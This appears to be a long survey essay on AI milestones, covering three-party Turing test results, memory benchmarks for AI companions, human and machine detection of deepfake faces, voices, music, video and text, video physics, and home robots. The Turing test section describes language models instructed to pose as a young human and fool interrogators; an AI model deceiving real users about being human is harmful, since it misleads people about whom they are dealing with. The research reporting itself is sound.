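A better-known conversation milestone is the Turing test. Turing proposed it in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think, using conversation as a proxy for thought. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, one human and one machine, and each tries to appear human. If the interrogator can't reliably pick out the human, the machine passes. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes, a forecast that people often treat as the pass mark.

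Early programs did well with a persona that excused their mistakes. In 1972 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby introduced PARRY, which imitated a patient with paranoia. Psychiatrists who read transcripts could not tell PARRY from real patients, partly because a paranoid patient may change the subject or refuse to answer. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced a third of the judges at an event in London that it was human. It claimed to be a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so the judges forgave its poor English and ignorance.

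Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who began this work at the University of California San Diego, have run more careful tests. Their first tests used a simpler format, in which the interrogator talks to a single witness and decides whether it is human. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) describes a public online test in which the best version of GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games, against 66% for real people. In the controlled test described in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), GPT-4 passed in 54% of games, against 67% for real people. ELIZA scored 22% in both tests.

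### The three-party test

In a Turing test with one witness at a time, the interrogator can call every witness human. Turing's original format prevents this by making the interrogator choose between a person and a machine. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first results from this format, and the peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added a longer test.

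The participants were 126 students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw both conversations side by side and had up to five minutes before choosing.

Some of the language models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, plus background such as recent news. Others were also told to adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA was included to check that the interrogators were paying attention. The table shows how often they chose the machine as the human, so a machine that nobody could tell from a person would score about 50%.

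| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | not tested |
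| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | not tested |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human significantly more often than they chose the real people it competed against. This was possible because they could only compare each witness with their own idea of how people behave. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have done equally well if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

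Critics often complain that such tests are too short. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that success in a few minutes of chat shows only that developers can optimise AI for a very simple version of the test, in which people don't perform well. The 15-minute test partly addresses this complaint. Its 205 new participants exchanged a median of 22 messages with each witness, and both language models passed again.

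More time may have helped interrogators a little. Among Prolific participants, LLaMa scored nine points lower in the longer test and ELIZA about ten points lower, but either drop could be due to chance, and the two tests had different participants. Within the 15-minute test, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which asked people to recognise human group discussions like those on social media, found no significant effect of length either.

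The test in the bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor is much longer, with two-hour interviews. Jones and Bergen also suggest trying expert interrogators, rewards for correct answers and practice with feedback.

### What passing showed

GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, a program from 1966, so the test does not measure general ability. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was too rude or sarcastic to match their idea of an AI. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Llama 3 70B imitated people better than GPT-4o did, so models can rank differently on imitation than on tests of reasoning.

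Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks alone cannot get a model through the test, although superficial flaws can make it fail, because it has to seem more human than half of the people it competes with. That seems right for conversation, since slang would not have helped ELIZA keep up a 15-minute chat. But a short chat does not require a witness to finish a week's work or remember what somebody said last month. GPT-4.5 passed early in 2025, when no model could replace an office worker, and OpenAI had withdrawn it before the longer test began. Etzioni had expected human-level AI to be here by the time a machine passed the full test, but he was wrong, at least about the standard version.

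The persona's effect may be more informative than the pass itself. GPT-4.5 won 36% of the time when the short instruction told it the goal, and 73% when it was also given a description of how to behave. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes. An employee who needed a page of directions for every new goal would not be much use, so a model that passed with only the short instruction would be better evidence of progress towards advanced AI.

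A conversation can also contain clues that people miss. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could identify which of two transcripts from the five-minute tests had a human witness. Across 557 pairs, GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, was right 89% of the time, compared with 55% for the original interrogators.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time overall. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 59% when the witness had a persona, so the persona misled it much as it misled people. GPTZero was still accurate when witnesses had personas, but it often failed to identify ELIZA as a machine, which Claude always did. GPTZero seems to recognise the way modern language models write, whatever persona they are given.

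Brooks predicted in 2018 that the press and researchers would outgrow the Turing test, but no earlier than 2022. He concluded that they had done so, because most coverage of ChatGPT did not mention the test. If he is right, many people had lost interest in AI's most famous milestone before any machine passed the standard version of the test.

### Memory and judgement over months

An AI companion that has talked with someone for half a year needs abilities that a 15-minute test cannot measure. It has to remember what the person said, notice when the facts change, and give advice that fits the whole history. Office work needs the same abilities, because an AI bookkeeper that forgets in June what a client explained in January will get the accounts wrong.

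The obvious way to provide memory is to give the model the entire conversation each time. Models can now process very long texts, but *AgentMemBench* (2026) points out that they retrieve information less accurately from the middle. Searching stored notes takes less computation, but *MemBuilder* (2026) finds that it loses the order of events. If Mia's software finds the note about the quarrel in March but misses the one about the reconciliation in May, she will offer sympathy for a quarrel that is over. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) introduces Memora, a benchmark that tests for this mistake. A correct answer must combine information from several conversations and leave out memories that are no longer true.

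Scores on the older memory benchmarks have risen quickly. LongMemEval, which Wu and colleagues published in 2024, tests how well an assistant answers questions about a long history of chats with a user. They found that commercial assistants and models with long inputs lost about 30% of their accuracy when they had to remember information across many sessions. By December 2025, Latimer and colleagues had reported in *Hindsight is 20/20* that their memory system raised a small model's score from 39% to 83.6%, and that a stronger model with the same system reached 91.4%. General AI progress contributed to these gains, but the engineering of the memory system contributed more.

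PersonaMem, another benchmark, tests whether a model keeps up with a user's changing preferences. When it appeared in 2025, leading models were right about half the time. Developers of newer memory systems have since competed on it. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) compares eight of these systems, with the same model writing the answers for each, which helps separate the effect of the memory system from that of the language model.

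Even 91.4% is not very good for a companion. If ten replies a day depend on remembering something, Mia would average almost one mistake a day. The tests are also short compared with a friendship. *AMA* (2026) gives the length of a standard LongMemEval history as about 115,000 tokens and of a conversation in LoCoMo, another popular benchmark, as about 16,600. Someone who exchanged 5,000 words a day with a companion would produce about 6,700 tokens a day, exceeding the LoCoMo length in three days, the LongMemEval length in less than three weeks, and reaching 1.2 million tokens in half a year. In October 2026, *DiaLong* (2026) introduced another benchmark, arguing that chatbots still lack the long-term memory of people and that existing tests do not measure it properly.

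### Brooks's conversational agent

The conversational agent that Brooks expected to be on sale in 2025 had to carry long-term context and not easily fall into recognisable, repeated patterns. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023, and thought products would then spread quickly because people already had smart speakers at home.

In January 2024 he decided that ChatGPT had met the condition about patterns. Whether it had depends on who has to recognise them, since people mostly can't in a short chat but GPTZero can. He thought the other condition was unmet because the model could use only the text in its current context. ChatGPT has been able to draw on all of a user's past conversations since April 2025, so a lenient judge could say that products with long-term context arrived exactly when he predicted.

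Brooks sets himself a stricter standard. He thinks language models lack episodic memory, meaning a record of particular past events, and he would probably say they also lack continuous updating of the model itself. He wants an agent that seems to understand "the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations", and stored notes are not enough for that. The benchmark scores suggest that the notes work better than his comments imply, but the benchmarks mostly test whether the system can find a fact, which doesn't guarantee that it will give sensible advice.

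A more informative milestone would therefore test memory and judgement. A thousand volunteers could talk to the same companion every day for six months. Each week, independent reviewers with access to the full record would check a random sample of replies. The companion would pass if fewer than 1% of the replies contradicted or overlooked something important in the record, and if reviewers rated its advice in the sixth month at least as highly as advice from a human who had read the same conversations. To catch companions that just agree with people, the test would also require the companion to give the same advice when a user asked again in a different mood, unless the facts had changed.

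Sampling ordinary replies is better than setting a quiz, because a system could pass a quiz with just a database of birthdays and pets' names. The six months would add to the product lag, as the bookkeeper's year would. But reviewers could publish the companion's error rate each month, so a forecaster could see whether mistakes became more frequent as the history grew. If the rate did not rise, the forecaster would have useful evidence well before the test ended.

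## Synthetic images, video, voices and text that people cannot detect

Synthetic content means images, video, voices, music or text made by AI. Convincing fake videos and convincing chatbots impress people for similar reasons, since until recently only a camera or a person could produce anything like them. The usual milestone is that people can no longer tell AI content from the real thing. Judging whether AI has reached it requires knowing who took the test, what they saw or heard, and how the researchers counted mistakes.

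### Hits, false alarms and d-prime

In a typical test, people look at a mixture of real and fake pictures and label each one. A *hit* is a fake that they call fake, and a *false alarm* is a real picture that they call fake. Hits alone show nothing, since somebody who always answers "fake" gets every one of them. Researchers therefore combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called *d-prime*:

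d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The formula assumes that every picture gives the viewer some impression of fakeness, and the viewer answers "fake" when that impression is strong enough. D-prime is the distance between the average impression from fake pictures and that from real ones.

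With 60% hits and 45% false alarms, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.45) is −0.13, so d-prime is about 0.38. A d-prime of zero is chance, and *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* describes 3 as close to perfect, so 0.38 is poor. If the viewers then hear a warning about fakes and become more suspicious, their hits might rise to 75% and their false alarms to 62%, but d-prime would still be about 0.37. The warning would make them answer "fake" more often without making them better at telling fake from real.

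### Faces

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5% overall, with 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text. The preprint's title, *As good as chance*, slightly overstates this evidence. The uncertainty range around each average included 50%, but the range for audio ran from 38% to 83%, so people could still be fairly good at detecting fake audio. A later meta-analysis of still faces only, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), found above-chance accuracy of 56.1% across 36 studies and 13,197 people.

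These averages combine very different generators. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) used StyleGAN3, a *generative adversarial network*, in which one neural network makes faces, another tries to tell them from real photographs, and each improves by competing with the other. Ordinary participants identified only about 30% of the fake faces, and their d-prime was below zero because they called real faces fake more often than fake ones. Super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at remembering faces, identified 41%. Five minutes of training, which pointed out errors such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, brought both groups above chance.

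Newer generators fooled people less often. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) showed 172 young adults faces from Adobe Firefly for 2.75 seconds each. Participants were right 65% of the time, with a d-prime of 0.85. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested 1,664 adults on portraits that ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 had made in July 2025, and participants were right 85% of the time.

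All three experiments took their real photographs from the same public collection, Flickr-Faces-HQ. StyleGAN3 was trained on that collection, so it could imitate the poses, lighting and camera quality of those photographs. ChatGPT-4o is a general-purpose system, and many participants in the 2026 experiment said they looked for a painting-like appearance, a clue associated with higher accuracy. People had also seen far more AI images by then. The experiments differed in other ways too, so it is unclear how much each factor contributed, but a medium can evidently become undetectable with one generator and detectable again with another.

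Some recent AI-generated images are still very hard for people to detect. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 users averaged 54% accuracy on 120 deliberately difficult images, including carefully chosen pictures from the generator Midjourney. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes research on everyday photographs, such as landscapes and interiors, in which people were substantially worse at detecting images from more advanced generators.

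Detection also depends on the viewer and the viewing conditions. Kim and Kim's participants scored nearly four points higher on a computer than on a phone, and accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to 66% among those in their sixties. Compression also hides clues. When Andreas Rössler and colleagues tested people on older face-swapping methods in *FaceForensics++* (2019), accuracy was 69% for videos at their original quality but 59% for heavily compressed ones.

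### Voices and music

Cloned voices have come closest to the milestone, at least in short recordings. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, cloned 40 speakers with a commercial tool, ElevenLabs, using about four minutes of speech from each. Fifty listeners heard one sentence per voice and called 58% of the clones and 62% of the real speakers human. Their d-prime, a measure of how well they could tell the two apart, was 0.10, not reliably different from zero. Synthetic voices that did not copy a particular person were much easier to detect, with a d-prime of 1.30.

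The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings, including the real ones, so listeners had fewer clues than they would on the phone. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*) used the same cloning tool with less editing. Their 300 listeners correctly identified 61% of clones and 67% of real voices, a d-prime of about 0.7. Listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones and 83% for clips that contained both. Unscripted clips tended to be longer, so Barrington and colleagues could not separate the two effects. They suggest that someone who doubts a caller should ask open-ended questions and keep the conversation going.

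People are also poor judges of their own ability to recognise cloned voices. Ivory and colleagues tested 172 people on both faces and voices, and participants were right about only 54% of the voices. Participants tended to be more confident when they were right about a face, but their confidence did not predict whether they were right about a voice.

Many listeners can't detect AI-generated songs either, even though songs are longer than these clips. *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) paired songs that users of the music generator Suno had posted online between 2023 and early 2025 with songs by independent musicians. Each song lasted 1.5 to 4 minutes. When 308 listeners heard randomly matched pairs and picked one song as AI, they were right 53% of the time, no better than chance. They were right 66% of the time when the two songs sounded alike, presumably because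 differences in style no longer distracted them. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better.

In another test, described in *Melody or Machine* (2025), listeners voted on which of two songs sounded more realistic, and some AI generators ranked above human musicians. Sounding realistic is a low standard for music, and *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) warns that such listening tests confuse being indistinguishable from human work with being good.

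### Video

People do no better than chance at telling short, silent clips from the best video generators apart from real footage. In *Synthetic Realities* (2025), Sarfraz, Karim and Kim showed 87 people 36 silent clips of eight to 12 seconds, half of them real, and let them replay each clip. Google's Veo 3 made some of the AI clips from written descriptions, another model animated still images, and a third extended real footage beyond the edges of the frame.

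| Type of clip | Judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Animated from a still image | 79% |
| Real | 64% |
| Real footage extended by AI | 49% |
| Made from a description by Veo 3 | 43% |

Viewers called 43% of the Veo 3 clips fake, but also 36% of the real ones, so d-prime was only about 0.18, compared with about 1.2 for the animated images. Fewer than half of all answers were "AI-generated", so the figures don't support Sarfraz and colleagues' conclusion that viewers were biased towards assuming clips were synthetic. The exception was real scenery, where viewers called slightly more than half of the clips fake.

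Each method contributed only six clips, each chosen by the designers as the best of several candidates. This is common practice. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) also screened its Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney videos for realism before testing them on anyone. Such selection is a fair way to test whether a patient faker can fool people, but it hides how often the generator fails.

People do better when the clips are less carefully selected. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people labelled randomly chosen clips, including some that AI had only partly altered, and were right 75% of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that fakes combining video, audio and text appear easier to detect than text or audio alone, probably because the parts have to agree.

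All these participants knew that some of what they saw or heard was fake. Ivory and colleagues point out that people scrolling through their phones have no such warning and may do worse.

### Text

Short texts are as hard to judge as the best fake images. According to the review in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), 4,600 participants in six experiments judged AI-written personal profiles correctly 50% to 52% of the time. Training raised accuracy for another kind of text to only about 55%. Readers of poetry were right 46.6% of the time, and rated the AI's poems higher than human poems for rhythm and beauty.

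People who often use language models for writing can do much better. Jenna Russell and colleagues (2025) asked such people to judge whether 300 non-fiction articles were written by AI, and the majority vote of five of them was wrong about only one. So text that most readers can't detect may be obvious to someone who reads AI prose every day.

Researchers also test which text readers prefer when they don't know who wrote it. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, had 28 writers with postgraduate training compete with three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. Expert judges preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases when the models worked from instructions and examples. After the researchers trained models further on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI writing in 62% of cases. General readers preferred the AI writing either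 way. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) finds the same split between experts and the public in many earlier studies of AI stories.

Experts also agree with one another more than general readers do. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), agreement about how well a passage matched an author's style was 0.58 among trained writers and 0.10 among general readers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A milestone based on expert judgement would therefore depend less on who was on the panel.

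### Automatic detectors

Software can find patterns that people miss, as GPTZero did in the Turing test transcripts. But a detector learns the traces left by particular generators, and a new generator may leave different ones. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested leading open-source detectors on fakes that circulated on social media in 2024. The detectors' performance fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images compared with earlier benchmarks. In *FakeParts*, the 80 human viewers beat every automatic detector.

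Music detectors show a similar weakness. *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring* (2026) tested five detectors trained to recognise songs from version 3.5 of Suno, and all scored above 98% on clean recordings. On music released between 2021 and 2026, the scores rose after that version came out in summer 2024 and then fell. The detectors may have failed to recognise traces left by newer generators, although the fall could have other causes.

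General-purpose models might avoid this problem, since they don't depend on the traces of one generator. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on the ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 portraits from the earlier experiment. In June 2026 the best models matched people in their twenties and thirties. A month later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties.

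Claude Fable 5 had the highest d-prime, 3.4, and recognised all 132 fakes, but it called 23% of the real photographs fake, which reduced its score to 88.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 answered "AI" for 87% of the pictures and scored 64%. People of every age showed almost no bias towards either answer. Each model received four labelled examples before it began, and the models' answers changed on about a quarter of the pictures across repeated runs with different examples.

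### Why some media came first

The dates in the table are when researchers tested people or published the result, so AI may have reached each point earlier.

| Medium | Near chance by | Material tested | What the generator had to get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 2021 | Passages by GPT-3 | Grammar, tone and a topic, over a few paragraphs |
| Faces | 2021 | Portraits by StyleGAN2 | One kind of still image |
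| Cloned voices | 2024 | Single sentences | One person's sound, with natural rhythm and stress |
| Songs | 2025 | Suno songs of up to four minutes | Singing, instruments and a repeating structure |
| Silent video | 2025 | Veo 3 clips of eight to 12 seconds | Hundreds of frames that agree with one another |

Convincing synthetic faces came early because the task was narrow. StyleGAN2's training photographs were all portraits, cropped so that the eyes and mouth were in nearly the same place in each. The model only had to produce still images, and the face did not have to match any earlier picture. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of fake faces and reports that untrained people were often near chance at telling them from real ones.

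A voice clone has to reproduce a particular person's timing as well as the sound of their voice. Developers solved this by training a model on many speakers, so that it needs only a short recording to imitate a new one. Ivory and colleagues also note that image generators became available before voice generators.

Video was harder because of its size. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second contains 240 images, and if a shirt's pattern changes between two of them, viewers can tell the clip is synthetic. Early systems made a few key frames and used other models to fill in the frames between them. Newer ones compress the whole clip and process its parts together, so that the last frame can depend on the first. LTX-Video, for instance, compresses video by a factor of 192.

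Content becomes difficult to fake when later parts have to agree with particular things that happened earlier, not just because it is long. A four-minute song is much longer than any of these clips, but it can repeat its chorus and has few facts to contradict.

### Objects and causes

A video generator can make a realistic eight-second clip of a woman putting her keys in a drawer without keeping any record of where the keys are, because she only has to move like a real person. In a film, she may open the drawer half an hour later, and the keys must still be there unless somebody took them.

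Viewers may not notice physical errors even in short clips. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) tracked the eyes of 40 people watching 80 clips, half real and half generated, and found no difference in how they looked at the two kinds. To know whether the physics is right, researchers have to check it separately.

In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Saman Motamed and colleagues tested whether video models can predict physical events. They filmed 66 events, such as solid objects colliding or liquids flowing, and had models continue each video from its opening. Two takes of a real event never match exactly, so a model scored 100% if its continuation was as close to the real one as a second take would be. The best model scored about 30%. Physical accuracy was unrelated to how realistic the videos looked. OpenAI's Sora had the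 lowest score, 10%, but its videos were the hardest for another AI model to tell from real ones.

In *VideoPhy-2* (2025), Hritik Bansal and colleagues asked human raters whether generated videos of everyday actions followed both the instructions and physical common sense. For the harder actions, only 22% of the best model's videos did both. The benchmark tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and later generators may do much better.

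People disagree about what such results show. OpenAI's 2024 technical report on Sora argued that larger video models could become general simulators of the physical world, though it said Sora could not yet show glass shattering correctly. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that a realistic video does not show that the model that made it understands the physical world. A video can continue in many plausible ways, and a generator needs to produce only one of them, whereas a system that plans its actions has to predict what each action would cause.

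*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), by Bingyi Kang and colleagues, supports LeCun. They trained video models on simulated balls that moved and collided according to simple laws. The models were accurate for motion like that in their training but failed outside that range, and making them larger did not fix this. The models seemed to copy the most similar example they had seen, and gave more weight to a ball's colour than to its speed.

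The best evidence on the other side comes from Google researchers. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Veo 3 could trace the edges of objects, simulate tool use and solve simple mazes without specific training for any of these tasks. A model that only matched the look of short clips would have no obvious way to solve a maze. But Veo 3 also failed often, and a model that solves some mazes may still lose track of the keys. For forecasting, whether this counts as understanding matters less than how long a video of an unfamiliar situation can run before it gets objects or cause and effect wrong.

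### What undetectable content says about advanced AI

By about 2021, most people could not tell fake faces from real ones. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, later estimated that GPT-3.5, a leading language model of 2022, had a time horizon of only about 36 seconds, meaning that it succeeded half the time on tasks that take people that long. AI could therefore produce a convincing portrait years before it could reliably do even a few minutes of office work, which shows that making such portraits did not require the abilities that computer work needs. Anyone who took the portraits as a sign of imminent advanced AI was wrong, because it has still not arrived more than four years later.

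StyleGAN's success was almost no evidence about whether advanced AI was near or far, because StyleGAN was a specialised system whose progress had little in common with progress in language models. Newer image and video generators share more of their methods with language models, but detectability still does not track general ability. People found StyleGAN3's faces far harder to detect than ChatGPT-4o's, although StyleGAN3 can do little except make pictures and ChatGPT-4o can also write, program and discuss a photograph.

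A long work that experts value without knowing its origin would be more informative. For example, an AI could write 20 novels of at least 80,000 words, each from a one-page brief. Nobody would edit the novels or choose between drafts, so the AI could not succeed by generating thousands and submitting the best. A publisher would mix its novels with 20 unpublished ones by established authors and send them all to experienced editors, who would not know that AI had written any of them. AI would reach the milestone if the editors recommended at least as many AI novels as human novels for publication, and found no more plot contradictions in the AI novels than in the human ones.

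Chakrabarty and Dhillon's result shows that AI can already beat human writers on style in short passages, so a novel would be informative mainly because of its length. The AI would have to remember what each character knows, prepare for events hundreds of pages ahead and revise early chapters when the plot changes. Long projects at a computer need similar abilities, though work such as bookkeeping also requires accurate facts, which a novelist can invent. A feature film would be an even harder test, but a failure would be less informative about computer work, because the AI might have planned the story perfectly and still shown objects moving in physically impossible ways.

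## Home robots and assistants that act for their users

Home robots and assistants that act for their users need a kind of reliability that short conversations and synthetic content do not test. Many viewers won't notice when a generated video gets physics wrong, but a robot that makes the same kind of mistake can break a glass. An assistant with access to someone's email and bank card can also do damage that is hard to undo.

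### Chores in an unfamiliar house

In 2023 a LessWrong author proposed a milestone in which a robot walks into a random house, does the laundry, cleans up and cooks a meal, then repeats this in several different houses. The robot may get about as much help as a house-sitter or new guest would need, such as a short talk with the owner about where things are and which appliances have quirks.

Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, had earlier suggested a smaller test, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar American home and makes a cup of coffee. It has to find the machine, the coffee, water and a mug, then work out which buttons to press. People often cite this as a test of AGI, but a robot could pass it after narrow training on the hundred best-selling coffee machines, many of which need only a pod and one button. Laundry, cleaning and cooking have much less in common than coffee machines do,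 so preparing a robot for all three in this way would take far more work.

The rule about help is good because most people know roughly what a guest may ask, and it excludes help from a remote operator. But the proposal doesn't specify how many houses the robot must visit, how often it must succeed or how much it may break, so a robot that cooked dinner properly in three houses and ruined it in seven could count as passing.

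### Why homes are difficult

Robots have trouble with touch. Brooks writes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that developers mostly train them on videos of people doing tasks, without any data on touch or force. In a few cases a person steers the robot instead, but this adds little information about touch. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who describes how people record a 10- to 30-second activity hundreds of times so that a neural network can learn to imitate it. The person steering can't feel the forces at the robot's wrist or anything its hands touch, and can do little with its fingers except open and close them. Holson guesses that the resulting movements are accurate to one to three centimetres.

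That is good enough for folding a towel, because a camera can show whether the grip is right and a small error does no harm. But it falls short for one of Holson's challenges for humanoid robots, which is to hang up a man's shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out and fasten at least one button.

Hands are a problem too. Most robot hands are still two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s, because nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry. Some newer robots have hands that sense touch. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes such hands on NEO, a home robot from the company 1X, but adds that good hardware still needs reliable autonomy. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, claims in *Introducing Helix 02* that touch sensors and cameras in the palms let its robot pick out individual pills.

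Homes also vary. In *π0.5* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence considers this a bigger challenge than dexterity, since even a simple task changes with a new room or new objects. Cloth is especially hard to handle because it has no fixed shape and no single correct place to hold it. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* notes that a slight slip of a finger can make it bunch up or fall. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* reports that a robot in a living room must also move through narrow paths between the furniture and sometimes free a hand mid-task.

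Training data could help with this variety, but it is scarce. Language models learned from text already on the internet, and there is no comparable supply of robot recordings. Physical Intelligence had about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in real homes when it trained π0.5, so it added data from other robots, spoken instructions and web data.

The robotics company Figure collects video of people's everyday activities through a phone app and wearable cameras, in a dataset called Index. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that every 1,000 hours of it contain 373 different tasks and 116 environments. Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* reports that by September 2026 the dataset was growing by about 35 minutes of video a second. If that rate held all day, it would add about 50,000 hours daily. But video shows only where a hand went, and a robot also needs data on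 how hard the hand squeezed.

Finally, a home robot works close to people. Factory robots have a red button that cuts power to their motors. A two-legged robot needs its motors to balance, so the button could make it fall on whoever pressed it. Brooks argues that the danger rises steeply with a robot's weight, and thinks this is why many companies now make light ones. NEO weighs 30 kilograms and has a soft body. However, a light robot can't carry much or steady an elderly person getting out of bed.

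Home robots have to work around the family, while factories can keep people out of the way. When BMW tried a Figure robot at its plant in South Carolina, it put up extra barriers and partitions, as Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* describes. The robot moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours.

### What home robots did in 2026

In January 2026 Figure released a video of a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher. *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026) reports that the task took four minutes and 61 separate actions, with no human intervention. The robot's system, Helix 02, depended on training data from the places where the robot would later work. So the video was evidence that the robot could work autonomously, but not that it could cope with an unfamiliar kitchen.

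A person may be remotely controlling 1X's NEO robot while it works in a customer's home. 1X began taking orders in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and planned its first American deliveries for 2026. For early owners, NEO can do basic tasks alone. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* explains that for anything else, they can book a session with a 1X employee, who sees through the robot's cameras and moves it using a virtual reality headset. Cooking is blocked at first.

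In an early trial for the press, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A human controlled all of these movements, so the AI did not cause the slowness or clumsiness.

1X is open about its remote operators and uses their sessions as training data. Other companies have been less open. At an event in October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests partly under remote control, which Elon Musk did not mention on stage. A robotaxi operator mostly gives the car guidance when its software requests help, whereas 1X's operator does the chore through the robot. If owners regularly booked operators, sales of 1X's NEO robot could grow without any improvement in AI.

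The best evidence about unfamiliar homes comes from a test that Figure published on 17 September 2026. It took a robot with a newer system, Helix 2.5, to 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) gives the rules, which Figure had fixed in advance:

| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy the living room | All 13 to 15 scattered toys are in a basket | One minute per toy |
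| Fold towels | The four corners of each towel meet to within an inch | Three minutes per towel |
| Make the bed | The pillows and both corners of the duvet are in the top third of the bed, and the cover is smooth | One minute per pillow and per side of the duvet |

Figure had trained the robot on these chores, but in other places and with other toys, towels and bedding. For each chore, it used the same version of the system in every home. An attempt counted as a failure if the robot only half-finished the chore or if a person stepped in for safety.

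The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. An otherwise identical system that had not first trained on Index succeeded in about 9% (Леви gives 8.3%). The people who scored this comparison did not know which system they were watching. Still, these are Figure's own results, and nobody has independently reviewed them, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*.

This is a much better test than a video, because the strict scoring and the number of homes make a lucky result unlikely. It also shows how far robots are from the LessWrong milestone. If a robot had a 56% chance of completing each of that milestone's three chores, and the attempts were independent, its chance of completing all of them in four houses would be 0.56¹², or about one in a thousand. It would need a success rate of about 94% per chore to have an even chance. Cooking, with its heat, knives and raw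 food, would probably be harder than anything Figure tested.

### Brooks on real homes

In 2018 Rodney Brooks predicted when a robot would be able to get around almost any American home, including its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. By August 2026 he thought even the product dates might be too early. He wrote that no laboratory had demonstrated the ability, and that the "homes" in companies' videos were film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody around. A company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, so he has more experience with robots in real homes than most of the people he criticises.

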